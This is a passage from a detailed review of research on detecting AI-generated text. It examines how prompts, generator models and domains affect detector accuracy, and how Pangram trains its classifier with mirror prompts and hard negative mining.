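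The measure was F1, which varies a little even when the prompt stays the same, because sampling produces a different essay each time. Koike and colleagues set up two baselines to estimate how much F1 would vary without an added instruction. For resampling, they generated twelve essays per question from the plain instruction and sorted them into twelve test sets. For paraphrasing, they had ChatGPT reword the instruction twelve times, with results such as "I kindly request you to compose an essay", and made one test set from each version.

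They then calculated the standard deviation of the twelve F1 scores in each condition:

σ = √( Σ (F_i − mean)² / 11 ), with the sum over the twelve test sets.

A detector that works equally well on every set has a standard deviation of 0. The paper's formula divides by 12, but the published figures match division by 11.

| Generator | What changed | HC3 detector | ArguGPT | ChatGPT as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
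| ChatGPT | Resampling only | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT | Paraphrased instruction | 4.07 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| ChatGPT | Added requirement | 12.76 | 6.69 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4 | Resampling only | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | Paraphrased instruction | 3.42 | 2.43 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | Added requirement | 4.13 | 14.38 | 1.26 |

Adding a requirement made detection scores vary more than paraphrasing or resampling did in all six comparisons. For the HC3 detector on ChatGPT's essays, the standard deviation was three times as large as with paraphrasing and more than twelve times as large as with resampling.

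### Two requirements did most of the damage

A standard deviation doesn't show whether all the requirements mattered or only a few. The F1 scores themselves do.

| Detector and generator | Plain instruction | Professional vocabulary | Varied words and sentences | Other nine requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector, ChatGPT | 78.2 | 37.9 | 56.8 | 73.2 to 83.9 |
| ArguGPT, ChatGPT | 96.4 | 74.0 | 88.1 | 95.1 to 97.2 |
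| ChatGPT as detector, ChatGPT | 94.3 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.0 to 95.1 |
| HC3 detector, GPT-4 | 12.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 7.6 to 13.3 |
| ArguGPT, GPT-4 | 84.0 | 40.9 | 50.9 | 70.4 to 84.9 |
| ChatGPT as detector, GPT-4 | 92.2 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 88.5 to 92.8 |

Koike and colleagues give the largest drop as 40.3 points, for the HC3 detector on ChatGPT's essays under the vocabulary requirement. But in their results, ArguGPT lost slightly more, 43.1 points, on GPT-4's essays under the same requirement.

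The human essays never changed, so every change in F1 comes from a change in recall. The scores imply that the HC3 detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the human essays throughout, and that its recall on ChatGPT's essays fell from about 69% to 25% when the prompt asked for professional vocabulary. ArguGPT's recall on GPT-4's essays fell from nearly 75% to about 25%.

Most of the other requirements had little effect. Without the vocabulary and style requirements, the HC3 detector's standard deviation on ChatGPT's essays would have been about 2.9 instead of 12.76, less than with paraphrasing. For ArguGPT on GPT-4's essays it would have been about 4.1, still above the 2.43 from paraphrasing, mainly because the request for effective transitions lowered F1 to 70.4. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two requirements about word choice can change a detector's score substantially,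 but not that any added sentence can.

The HC3 detector's scores on GPT-4's essays vary fairly little, with a standard deviation of 4.13, only because they were already so low. It flagged about 7% of the plain GPT-4 essays, no more than the share of human essays it flagged, so it did no better than guessing. With the vocabulary requirement added, it caught about two essays in 500.

ChatGPT's score as a detector was both stable and high, with an F1 that never fell below 88. Koike and colleagues suggest that the ten example essays exposed it to a wide range of expression. Those examples also came from the same collection of student essays as the test, so it had samples of these students' writing, whereas the HC3 detector had learned about human text mostly from Reddit answers.

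The vocabulary and style requirements also changed the essays' wording the most, as measured by how many words and phrases the essays with and without each requirement shared. One of GPT-4's plain essays begins "Education and sports are two integral parts of a student's life." With the vocabulary requirement, the essay on the same question begins "Educational institutions universally grapple with the conundrum" and contains many more words that are rare on Wikipedia. A detector that has learned which words a chat model usually uses will be less certain when the prompt requires different ones.

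Vocabulary also affects how detectors classify human writing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Liang and colleagues, who ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT had enriched the essays' vocabulary. The detectors treated plain wording as a sign of AI, which does the most harm to people still learning the language.

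### Instruction-following as the cause

Koike and colleagues propose that prompts affect detection because current models follow instructions well. A model that follows instructions poorly will write much the same essay with or without the request for professional vocabulary. If they are right, prompts should affect detection more as models get better at following instructions.

To test this, they repeated the experiment with davinci-002, an OpenAI model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They also measured how often each model followed its instructions. For each requirement, they took 45 pairs of essays, one written with the requirement and one without, and asked GPT-4 whether the first essay in each pair met it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together complied 87.1% of the time, and davinci-002 complied 49.3% of the time.

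The two trained detectors were much steadier on davinci-002's essays. With an added requirement, the standard deviation was 1.44 for the HC3 detector and 0.32 for ArguGPT. For ChatGPT as a detector it was 1.17, about the same as on the other models' essays. Paraphrasing the instruction gave larger standard deviations for all three, at 4.14, 0.51 and 1.51 respectively. The 4.14 is almost the same as the 4.07 for ChatGPT's essays, so the wording of the prompt did affect davinci-002's writing, but the added requirements had little effect.

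This fits the hypothesis, but davinci-002 differs from the other two models in more than how well it follows prompts. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, describe it as the last available model in its family without reinforcement learning, and note that instruction tuning also changes a model's style. Post-training can also change how detectable the text is overall. *SPADE* (2026) reports that its detector had an average AUROC of 0.944 on the post-trained versions of three model families in RAID and 0.776 on the base versions.

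Koike and colleagues also ran the models at different temperatures, with davinci-002 at 0.6, GPT-4 at 1.0 and ChatGPT at 1.3. The lower temperature could by itself limit how far an added instruction shifts the vocabulary. ArguGPT's F1 on davinci-002's essays was never below 96.7, and its scores may have been so far above the threshold that a moderate change in wording would not have shown up in the F1.

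The compliance scores are also hard to interpret. When GPT-4 judged a pair, the prompt told it that the plain essay did not meet the requirement, which was often untrue. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were judged to have complied with the request for correct spelling only 44.4% of the time, presumably because their plain essays already had few spelling mistakes. Koike and colleagues checked the judgements by asking paid online workers whether they agreed, and 87% of the time they did. However, the workers saw each judgement before giving their own, which may have inclined them to accept it.

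The essays met the vocabulary requirement 91.1% of the time and the style requirement 93.3%. They met the logical organisation requirement every time, but it changed the HC3 detector's F1 on ChatGPT's essays by less than a point. Following an instruction evidently changes the detection score only if it changes something the detector responds to.

A better test keeps the model fixed and varies only the instruction. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, using zero-shot detectors, which Koike and colleagues had left out. They had a post-trained open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, continue from either a question or the opening of a human document. Then they put the same text inside an instruction, such as one to continue the text for about 150 words and output nothing else. Across seven datasets, the average AUROC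 of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.715 without the instruction to 0.515 with it.

Fast-DetectGPT uses the same two quantities as Binoculars but subtracts one from the other instead of dividing. Apart from a scaling factor, its score is

score = log cross-perplexity − log-perplexity,

and a high score means AI. On most of the datasets, the instruction left the perplexity about where it was and lowered the cross-perplexity, so the AI texts' scores moved towards those of the human texts.

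The model and the human texts were the same in both conditions, so the instruction must have caused the change in score here. The size of the effect depends on the detector's scoring models. Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.825 on the same kind of instructed text when it used Falcon 7B instead of a small Qwen model. The experiment also compares an instruction with no instruction, which is a bigger change than adding a requirement. It is still uncertain whether the effect grows as a model gets better at following instructions. Testing this would take several versions of one model from different stages of its post-training, all run at the same temperature.

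### Detailed and simplified prompts in 2026

Both trained detectors in Koike and colleagues' study learned from a narrow range of prompts. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C-ReD*, used a wider range for a Chinese benchmark of 12,997 human texts and 115,613 texts by nine models, aiming to reflect how people really use these models. They took the school composition questions from China's national college entrance examination. For news, film reviews, online answers and academic writing, they had language models draft templates, selected the best by hand, and filled in real headlines, film titles and questions. The prompts are plausible requests, but apart from the exam questions they were not collected from users.

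Qing and colleagues turned every human and AI text into a single plain paragraph without headings, bullet points or markdown, which should remove formatting shortcuts like the line breaks in M4. They also rejected AI texts that repeated a longer string of characters than the human texts in the same domain did, allowing a small margin.

They then tested how much the detail in a prompt matters, using academic writing by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. The original prompt for an abstract included the paper's title and keywords, with instructions to cover the background, problem, methods, findings and significance in rigorous language. The simplified prompt included only the title and a word count. For introductions, only the original prompt included the paper's abstract.

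The detectors were the two sizes of OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, before and after fine-tuning on C-ReD. The table shows their AUROC.

| Detector | Generator | Before, original prompt | Before, simplified | After, original prompt | After, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | GPT-4o | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.957 | 0.920 |
| RoBERTa-base | Qwen2.5 | 0.331 | 0.327 | 0.965 | 0.950 |
| RoBERTa-large | GPT-4o | 0.403 | 0.394 | 0.987 | 0.969 |
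| RoBERTa-large | Qwen2.5 | 0.369 | 0.395 | 0.991 | 0.983 |

Before fine-tuning, the detectors performed at or below chance, so the small gaps between the two prompts are little evidence of which one makes the text harder to recognise.

After fine-tuning, all four scores were slightly lower on the simplified prompts. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o with both detectors (p = 0.01 and 0.03) but not for Qwen2.5 (p = 0.21 and 0.23), with uncertainty estimated by redrawing the test texts at random 1,000 times. Qing and colleagues conclude that simplifying the prompt does not substantially impair detection. In the worst case, though, the share of pairs in which the detector rated a human text as more likely to be AI-written than an AI text rose from 4.3% to 8.0%.

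These results look much more reassuring than those of Koike and colleagues, partly because the measure differs. For this comparison, *C-ReD* uses only AUROC, which can stay high even when a detector with a fixed threshold makes many errors. This happened with DeBERTa when Baidya and colleagues moved it from HC3 to ELI5. Recall could therefore still have fallen sharply in *C-ReD*.

The prompts also changed in different ways in the two studies. Qing and colleagues removed guidance about content and structure, and neither of their simplified prompts asked for unusual vocabulary. Requirements about structure mostly had little effect in the earlier experiment too, so the two sets of results may not conflict on this point.

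A third possibility is that fine-tuning on many templates made the detectors less dependent on any one of them. *C-ReD* can't show this because it has no detector trained on a single template for comparison. But *Investigating the Influence of Prompt-Specific Shortcuts in AI Generated Text Detection* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors relied on features specific to the prompts used to generate their training data, and that training on more varied prompts improved detection across models and tasks.

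Changing the kind of text reduced detection performance far more than simplifying the prompt did. When Qing and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base only on film reviews, with GPT-4o as the generator, its AUROC was 1.000 on film reviews and 0.583 on news. Fine-tuning on question answering carried over better to the Chinese answers in M4, where the prompts, sources and models were all different. RoBERTa-large reached 0.889 on ChatGPT's answers there and 0.745 on davinci-003's, up from 0.568 and 0.399.

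Other studies suggest that the effect of a prompt depends on the task. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), detectors calibrated on peer reviews from one prompt had almost the same recall on reviews from a differently framed prompt. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) asked language models to recognise their own answers to student assignments, and telling the generator to adopt a persona made little difference for programming tasks. Some prompts include sample texts for the model to imitate, as in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, so a few prompt templates will not cover everything people ask for.

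For student essays, whether the prompt contains the student's own writing may matter more. Gehring and Paaßen (2025, *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*) collected 916 human essays and had GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 produce several versions of them. Some prompts gave only the assignment, while others included the student's essay and asked the model to correct or rewrite it. They trained RoBERTa on untouched human essays and essays the models wrote from the assignment alone, then tested it on a different collection of essays.

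The detector separated those two kinds with an AUROC of 0.998. Many universities allow students to use AI for corrections, so Gehring and Paaßen also measured how well it could tell a human essay revised by AI from one written entirely by AI. The AUROC was 0.876 when the model had only corrected the student's language and 0.710 when it had rewritten the essay. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the rewritten essays, the detector caught 30% of the fully AI-written ones.

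## Detectors trained under 168 conditions

Koike and colleagues changed a prompt one sentence at a time and ran three detectors on the resulting texts. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) varied the prompt, model and domain, and trained a separate detector for every combination. They then tried to explain the detectors' failures by measuring how the language differed between the training and test texts.

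### Six prompts, seven models, four domains

Xia and colleagues collected 3,000 human texts in each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to factual questions. Seven open models, all post-trained, wrote a counterpart to every human text under each of six prompts, for a total of 504,000 AI texts. The models were Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, Solar, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and three sizes of Qwen2.5.

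| Prompt | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A title, summary or question, and a target length |
| Step by step | The same, plus "Let's think step by step" |
| Worked instruction | Steps written by a person, illustrated with one human text |
| Style | One human text to imitate, ignoring its topic |
| Three examples | Three human texts, laid out as earlier answers in a chat |
| Self-refinement | The zero-shot prompt, then requests to criticise the draft and make it sound more human |

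The researchers cleaned the human and AI texts before training the detectors. In the human texts, they standardised punctuation and spacing and removed duplicates, web and e-mail addresses, emojis, article dates, non-English text and very short texts. From the AI texts, they deleted openings such as "Certainly!", section titles, bullet points, numbered lists, placeholders, character counts, notes about the generation process, and the DeepSeek model's reasoning.

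Some generation artefacts remained after cleaning. One AI abstract in the paper contains the phrase "Here's a structured summary", and another begins with the stray word "Refined". A review reads "a huge difference in terms of picture quality I can now get", apparently because a dash is missing. The cleaning rules for AI texts deleted certain dashes, so they may have created this artefact.

Length matching was also incomplete. The zero-shot prompt stated the length of the human text, but the style and three-example prompts did not, and the worked instruction stated it only for news. Even when a prompt stated the length, the output didn't always match it. For one human review of 859 characters, Llama's zero-shot version has about 290 characters and its three-example version about 1,200. A detector could therefore still learn from length, and what it learned would depend on the prompt.

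Xia and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained networks, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They trained each detector on about 1,500 human texts and 1,500 AI texts for a single combination of prompt, model and domain. There were 168 combinations, so they trained 168 detectors per network, or 336 in total.

### Three transfer tests

Under the conditions they were trained on, the detectors were mostly more than 97% accurate on abstracts, news and reviews. Accuracy on question answering ranged from 82% to 100%. The lowest accuracy was 78%, on news that Llama wrote from three examples.

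The transfer tests changed one condition at a time. The model and domain tests used only the zero-shot prompt.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Model and domain | 80 to 89% accuracy to and from the three-example prompt, with small effects for the others |
| Model | Prompt and domain | Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama, while other pairs were more stable |
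| Domain | Prompt and model | As low as 57% from abstracts to news, with better transfer to news from reviews and question answering |

The prompt test used the same human texts for every prompt, so accuracy could fall only if the detector missed more AI texts. With equal numbers of human and AI texts and few false positives, a detector with 80 to 89% accuracy misses roughly 20 to 40% of the AI texts.

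The drop came mainly from training on texts from one prompt and testing on texts from another. The difficulty of detecting texts written from three examples explains little of it, since RoBERTa averaged 96% on them when it had trained on them, compared with 98% on zero-shot texts.

The form of the three-example prompt may be partly responsible. It contains three titles, each followed by an abstract, and then a fourth title, but no instruction to write an abstract. In the printed example, the DeepSeek model produced notes on what the study probably did, under labels such as "Key Observations". Llama's three-example review ends with a list of pros and cons. If many outputs were like these, a detector trained on this prompt's outputs and tested on another's, or the reverse, was also being tested on a different kind of document.

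The worked instruction had the opposite effect on Llama's answers to factual questions. RoBERTa's accuracy was 85% on the zero-shot answers and 100% on those written from the worked instruction. The worked-instruction answers all followed the same three steps, which could make them easy to recognise without making the detector useful on other text.

### Following one feature

To explain the failures, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features, including verb tenses, pronouns, sentence length and readability. For each feature, they took the human average minus the AI average in the training texts, and the same difference in the test texts. The shift is

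shift = (human − AI in training) − (human − AI in test).

They then calculated the correlation between the shifts and the detectors' accuracies across all pairs of training and test conditions, ignoring its sign. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the points lie on a straight line.

One feature is the number of short sentences (ten words or fewer). The table applies the formula to a single review of a television antenna and Llama's versions of it, whereas the analysis used averages over whole sets of texts.

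| Text | Short sentences | Human − AI | Shift after training on the worked instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | | |
| Zero-shot | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Step by step | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Style | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three examples | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-refinement | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Worked instruction | 0 | 5 | 0 |

For Llama's reviews, this feature's correlation with accuracy was above 0.7. Detectors trained on reviews from the worked instruction were 99.95% accurate on more reviews from that prompt, but did much worse on reviews from other prompts.

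This could happen because a detector trained on AI reviews with no short sentences can treat any short sentence as a sign of a human author. It will then miss AI reviews that contain one or two. A detector trained on zero-shot reviews should have less trouble with reviews that have no short sentences, because it would score them as even less human.

### What the correlations can show

The relationship was much weaker when Xia and colleagues pooled all the models and domains. The table gives the strongest feature for each kind of change. The last column shows how many of the 80 features remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of features tested.

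| What changed | Pairs of conditions | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Features left (DeBERTa, RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,008 | Passive voice, 0.109 | Present tense, 0.116 | 2, 3 |
| Model | 196 | Past tense, 0.416 | "It", 0.385 | 15, 28 |
| Domain | 112 | Passive voice, 0.296 | Passive voice, 0.287 | 0, 0 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with the feature. For prompts, the best feature accounts for about 1%. For models, past tense accounts for 17%.

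A correlation can survive the correction without mattering much. With 1,008 pairs, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass, but with 112 pairs the threshold is about 0.32. Passive voice therefore fails for domains even though its correlation there is nearly three times as large. Xia and colleagues infer that changing the domain shifts the language broadly rather than through one dominant feature. They may be right, but four domains would be too few to identify a dominant feature if there were one.

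The results also depend on the type of correlation. Comparing ranks instead of raw values changed DeBERTa's leading features for prompts from numerals and passive voice to "she", "he" and short sentences.

A more basic problem is that the shift is signed. If prompts A and B differ by 2 on some feature, the shift is 2 for a detector trained on A and tested on B, and −2 for one trained on B and tested on A. If accuracy drops from 100% to 70% in both cases, the correlation is zero, even though every failure comes with a large shift. The correlation reflects only how much worse transfer is in one direction than in the other.

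The three-example prompt was difficult in both directions, so most of its effect would cancel out. The problem with Llama seems to occur mainly in one direction, from Qwen and Solar to Llama. This difference could explain why the correlations are so much higher for models than for prompts. It also means that the low figure for prompts is not good evidence that linguistic features are unimportant there.

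The high correlations in single settings have a different weakness, which is that each is based on only six prompts. There were 56 such settings, one for each combination of network, model and domain. The strongest feature's correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.76 and exceeded 0.7 in seven settings. Each setting has 36 pairs of prompts, but all 36 shifts are differences between the same six averages, so they contain much less information than 36 independent measurements would.

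With 80 features, one will probably fit those six values well by luck. If the features had independent, normally distributed random values, the best of them would typically reach about 92% of the highest correlation any feature could have. Real features overlap, but the best of even 20 independent ones would typically reach about 85%. A correlation of 0.75 therefore shows that transfer was lopsided in that setting, but is weak evidence about which feature was responsible.

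Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations do not establish causes. One could test the short-sentence explanation by splitting or joining sentences in the AI reviews and rerunning the same detectors, much as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did with line breaks. Without such a test, we cannot rule out that the detectors use something that merely accompanies short sentences, such as a review's length or the order of its points.

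They also conclude that the two networks rely on different features. In the model test, for example, the correlation for "it" was 0.385 with RoBERTa and 0.236 with DeBERTa. Both networks had the same texts and therefore the same shifts, so the difference must come from their accuracies. But past tense correlated moderately with both (0.324 for RoBERTa and 0.416 for DeBERTa), so their cues may overlap considerably.

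Pudasaini and colleagues used a more direct method, SHAP, to estimate how much each linguistic feature contributed to their detectors' scores. The most influential features differed markedly between their two training datasets. This supports the general idea that a detector's cues depend on its training data, though it doesn't identify the cues in Xia and colleagues' networks.

### Matching the generators

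In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) concluded that prompts matter less than the choice of generators. From the MAGE benchmark, they kept only texts in which a model had continued the first 30 words of a human document. They then added three newer models, so that their data covered ten domains and 30 models from seven families. Their detector was a linear classifier with 284 linguistic features.

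El Attar and colleagues studied prompts in a small additional experiment, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. MAGE contains AI continuations of text from this forum. A second collection contains replies that GPT, Llama and Mistral models wrote on request. They trained detectors on one collection and tested them on the other, first with all the models and then with only the OpenAI and Llama models.

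| Training and test texts | Accuracy, all models | Accuracy, OpenAI and Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on continuations, tested on replies | 48% | 85% |
| Trained on replies, tested on continuations | 78% | 91% |

Matching the generators clearly helped. But the prompts differed between training and test in all four cases, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the prompt. The classifier was 99% accurate when trained and tested on the replies. The gap between 99% and 85% could be due largely to the prompts, but other differences between the collections could also contribute.

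A lack of matching also does not seem to fully explain the 48% result. The training data for that test came from many models, including OpenAI and Llama models. The classifier caught 26% of the AI replies overall, so even if it missed every Mistral reply, it caught at most 39% of the GPT and Llama ones. After training on OpenAI and Llama alone, it caught 90%. Training on text from the other models had apparently made the classifier worse at recognising these two families. The ratio of AI to human texts in the training data also changed, from 4.5 to 1.4, although the classifier was set to give both classes equal weight.

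This result suggests that adding more generators doesn't always improve a training set. A linear classifier uses one set of feature weights for all of them. If older models produce repetitive text and newer ones do not, a weight that helps detect text from one group can make it harder to detect text from the other.

In their main experiments, El Attar and colleagues also left whole model families or domains out of training. On average, the F1 fell from 74 to 62 when they left out the family being tested, and from 90 to 80 when they left out the domain. The AUROC stayed at about 0.96 in both cases, so much of the loss came from a threshold that didn't suit the new texts. Xia and colleagues report only accuracy, so a poorly suited threshold could also explain some of their failures.

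Three measures of lexical richness (roughly, how varied the vocabulary is) did transfer well. Using only these, the classifier reached an F1 of 89 on four new domains with texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 81 using all 284 features. Some of the other features evidently fitted the training data in ways that did not carry over.

A detector in ordinary use might not get the same benefit. One of the three measures counts the words in a text that occur nowhere else in the collection being tested, but a teacher with a single essay has no such collection. The count also depends on how the researchers built the collection. GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about the same subjects, and any word both used did not count as unique.

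Xia and colleagues found almost no link between vocabulary variety and detector failures across prompts, with correlations below 0.04. This is compatible with El Attar and colleagues' result, because a feature that varies little between prompts can be useful for detection even though its small shifts will not predict where detectors fail.

### Five models the detectors had not seen

Baidya and colleagues found much better transfer between models. They trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers in HC3 and tested them on answers from five small open chat models, with 200 answers per model for each of their two datasets. On HC3's questions, RoBERTa had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 for every model.

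Changing the dataset was riskier. On ELI5, DeBERTa's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.61 whichever model wrote the answers, while ELECTRA's stayed between 0.91 and 0.97. Baidya and colleagues conclude that the domain is the main obstacle. However, most of HC3 also comes from Reddit's ELI5 forum, so the kind of question barely changed. The way the human answers were collected probably changed more, since DeBERTa gave most of the human texts in the ELI5 dataset a high AI score.

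Simpler classifiers, trained on numerical summaries of each text's meaning, did worse on new models. One scored 0.992 on Llama 2 but only 0.818 on Llama 3.1. Good transfer between chat models therefore depends on the detector, and models from the same family are not necessarily similar.

Baidya and colleagues also measured how far each new model's texts were from ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's internal representation. All six correlations between this distance and the drop in AUROC were negative, and one was statistically significant, whereas they had expected a greater distance to mean a larger drop. A small Qwen model's texts were among the closest to ChatGPT's, yet they caused the largest drop for both BERT and DistilBERT.

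This may be because distance doesn't account for direction. A detector should still catch text that is far from ChatGPT's if it is even farther from human writing. But text that differs only slightly from ChatGPT's can cross the threshold if the difference brings it closer to human writing. For example, losing its last short sentence should not help an AI review evade detection, but gaining two might.

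### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The three studies cover different ranges of models. Xia and colleagues used large chat models from 2024 and 2025, and Baidya and colleagues tested small chat models on detectors trained on ChatGPT. El Attar and colleagues included models as small as 77 million parameters, and families such as OPT that mostly continue text and were not trained as assistants. In RAID, base and chat models shared few of the activations that best revealed their text. It makes sense that matching the generators matters most when the models differ this much.

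Prompts vary just as widely. Adding "Let's think step by step" may hardly change a news article, while three examples without an instruction can produce a different kind of document. In the student essays, requests about word choice caused most of the drop in detector performance. An average over several prompts depends heavily on how many of them change features the detector uses, so none of these studies can give a general ranking of prompts and models.

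Unlike both, a new domain usually replaces the human texts as well, so it can also lead to more false accusations. Qing and colleagues found near-chance transfer from film reviews to news, which fits Xia and colleagues' poor result from abstracts to news. Neither comparison shows how many of the errors were human texts labelled as AI.

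## Pangram: AI copies matched to human documents

In many of the datasets described so far, human and AI texts differed in length, formatting and other ways that had little to do with authorship. Pangram Labs, whose detector reached 99.3% recall in the RAID contest, tries to remove these differences before training. For each human document in its training set, a language model writes a counterpart on the same topic and at about the same length. The company then looks for human texts that its detector wrongly flags as AI and adds them to the training set, along with an AI counterpart for each. Its founders describe both steps in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024).

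### Mirror prompts

Emi and Spero generate AI texts with mirror prompts, each of which uses details from a human document to request a text that matches it in topic and length. They warn that if a developer instead collected human documents and had a model write the same number of texts without matching them, a classifier could overfit to the topics, length and default level of sophistication of the model's texts.

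For a review, the details are the star rating, the business's name and the word count. If someone gave a café four stars in 120 words, the mirror prompt is a request for a four-star review of that café in around 120 words.

A student essay has no star rating or business name to copy, so Emi and Spero sometimes use two steps. They show the model the essay and ask for a good title and nothing else. Then they ask it to write an essay of about the same length with that title.

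Another version gives the model a topic and the opening sentences of the original, such as a Wikipedia article, and asks it to start with those sentences. This steers the model towards the original's style. Both texts also begin with the same human sentences, so the classifier cannot use the opening to tell them apart.

Emi and Spero adjust the prompts by hand for each domain because models add different extras to different kinds of text. An essay, for example, may come with a title or an introductory line, so the prompt often ends by telling the model not to include a title, a word count or anything but the essay. Filters then search the output for the most obvious remaining tells.

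Pangram lists specific filters only for its test set of 1,976 documents. If an AI text's first paragraph began with "Sure", "Here is a", "Title:", "Abstract:", "I have:" or "I'm happy to help", Pangram deleted the paragraph. It rejected AI texts under 50 words, since most of these were refusals. It also standardised spacing, quotation marks and unusual characters, and removed emojis. Pangram describes these steps as preparation of the AI texts and does not mention applying them to the human ones. If the human texts kept their curly quotation marks, the cleaning would have created a shortcut much like the double spaces in M4.

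A mirror can't match its human original in every way. The review prompt contains nothing about what happened during the visit, so the model has to invent details or stay vague. Models also miss the requested length, as Llama did in Xia and colleagues' data. A detector can learn from such differences, and some of them would disappear if a user supplied real details.

### Hard negative mining

The training pool held about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier to keep out AI text. Generating a mirror for each one would have cost too much and probably added little. When Emi and Spero trained classifiers on increasingly large random samples, performance levelled off at around 40,000 texts per domain, human texts and mirrors combined. Even with 100,000 per domain, accuracy did not rise above 98%. In *How does Pangram work?*, the company's explanation for general readers, Aerts (2026)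 calls that error rate, one document in 50, "egregiously bad" for AI detection.

Emi and Spero's explanation is that most texts are too easy. In ordinary training, the loss for one text is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and the resulting correction to the network's output score has size 1 − p. An easy text with p = 0.999 produces a correction of 0.001. A human text that the network scores as 99% likely to be AI has p = 0.01 and produces a correction of 0.99, as much as 990 easy texts. Few randomly sampled texts are misclassified this confidently.

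Hard negative mining searches for them. A "negative" is a human text, and a hard one is a text the detector gets wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of human documents, generate a mirror of each, and train a detector on both.
2. Run the detector on the whole pool of human documents. Every "AI" label is a false positive, because people wrote all of them.
3. Select up to 10,000 false positives per domain and generate a mirror of each.
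4. Add these human texts and their mirrors to the training set, and train a new detector.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the new detector is no better than the previous one.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags formal hotel reviews. If the company added only the human reviews to the training set, the network could learn that every formal hotel review is human, and it would then miss the AI ones. The mirrors in step 3 prevent this by putting a formal AI review beside each human one, so the network has to find a difference other than formality.

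The search needs a very large pool. At the first detector's error rates, the 15 million reviews would produce about 270,000 false positives, but the 23,000 pieces of student writing would produce fewer than 200. Emi and Spero left student writing out of the mining because there were too few examples.

They set aside about 4 million human documents to measure the result. The table gives the false-positive rates for some of the ten domains.

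| Domain | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email (left out of training) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average of all ten domains | 2.29% | 0.02% |

This is a very large improvement, and the detector had not seen these documents. But all of them except the email came from the same collections as its training data. For the 1,976-document test set, Emi and Spero copied some of the texts by hand from websites. They describe the detector's false-positive rate on this set as a third of GPTZero's rate of about 2%. That is about 0.7%, more than 30 times the average in the table, although they may have used an earlier version of the detector.

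The table also covers only human texts. A detector that had simply become less likely to label any text as AI would show the same fall, and Emi and Spero don't give recall before and after mining. The mirrors should have prevented this, and the detector caught over 97% of the text from each of eight models in the test set. However, the threshold for that test allowed a false-positive rate of 1%, 50 times as high as 0.02%.

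Mining also appears to have worked alongside a broader choice of human texts. The pool included 165,000 texts by people writing in English as a second language. The finished detector flagged none of the 91 essays by non-native speakers in Liang and colleagues' dataset, many of which earlier detectors had flagged. It flagged 0.09% of a separate collection of 5,600 essays by undergraduates at Asian universities.

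### The email test and the missing comparison

Emi and Spero left all email out of training to see how the detector handles an unfamiliar domain. They tested it on emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed.

The Pangram paper gives two different false-positive rates for email after mining. In its table, mining in the other domains lowers the rate from 6.60% to 0.00%. Elsewhere, the paper puts the rate after mining at 0.8%, with about 2% of AI emails missed. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because if the true rate were 0.8%, a sample of 1,000 emails would have no false positives only about 0.03% of the time.

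A third result may explain the discrepancy. Emi and Spero also retrained the detector on Enron email, and it then made no errors on 1,000 messages they had kept back. If the 0.00% comes from that test, it is the error rate for a domain the detector had trained on. The 0.8% is the safer figure for an unfamiliar domain. That rate would still be good evidence of generalisation, because it would mean that mining in other domains had cut the errors on email to about an eighth, but it is 40 times the average for the held-out documents.

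Emi and Spero also write that performance on student writing did not change, but their table shows false positives falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. If the table is right, mining in other domains reduced them there too.

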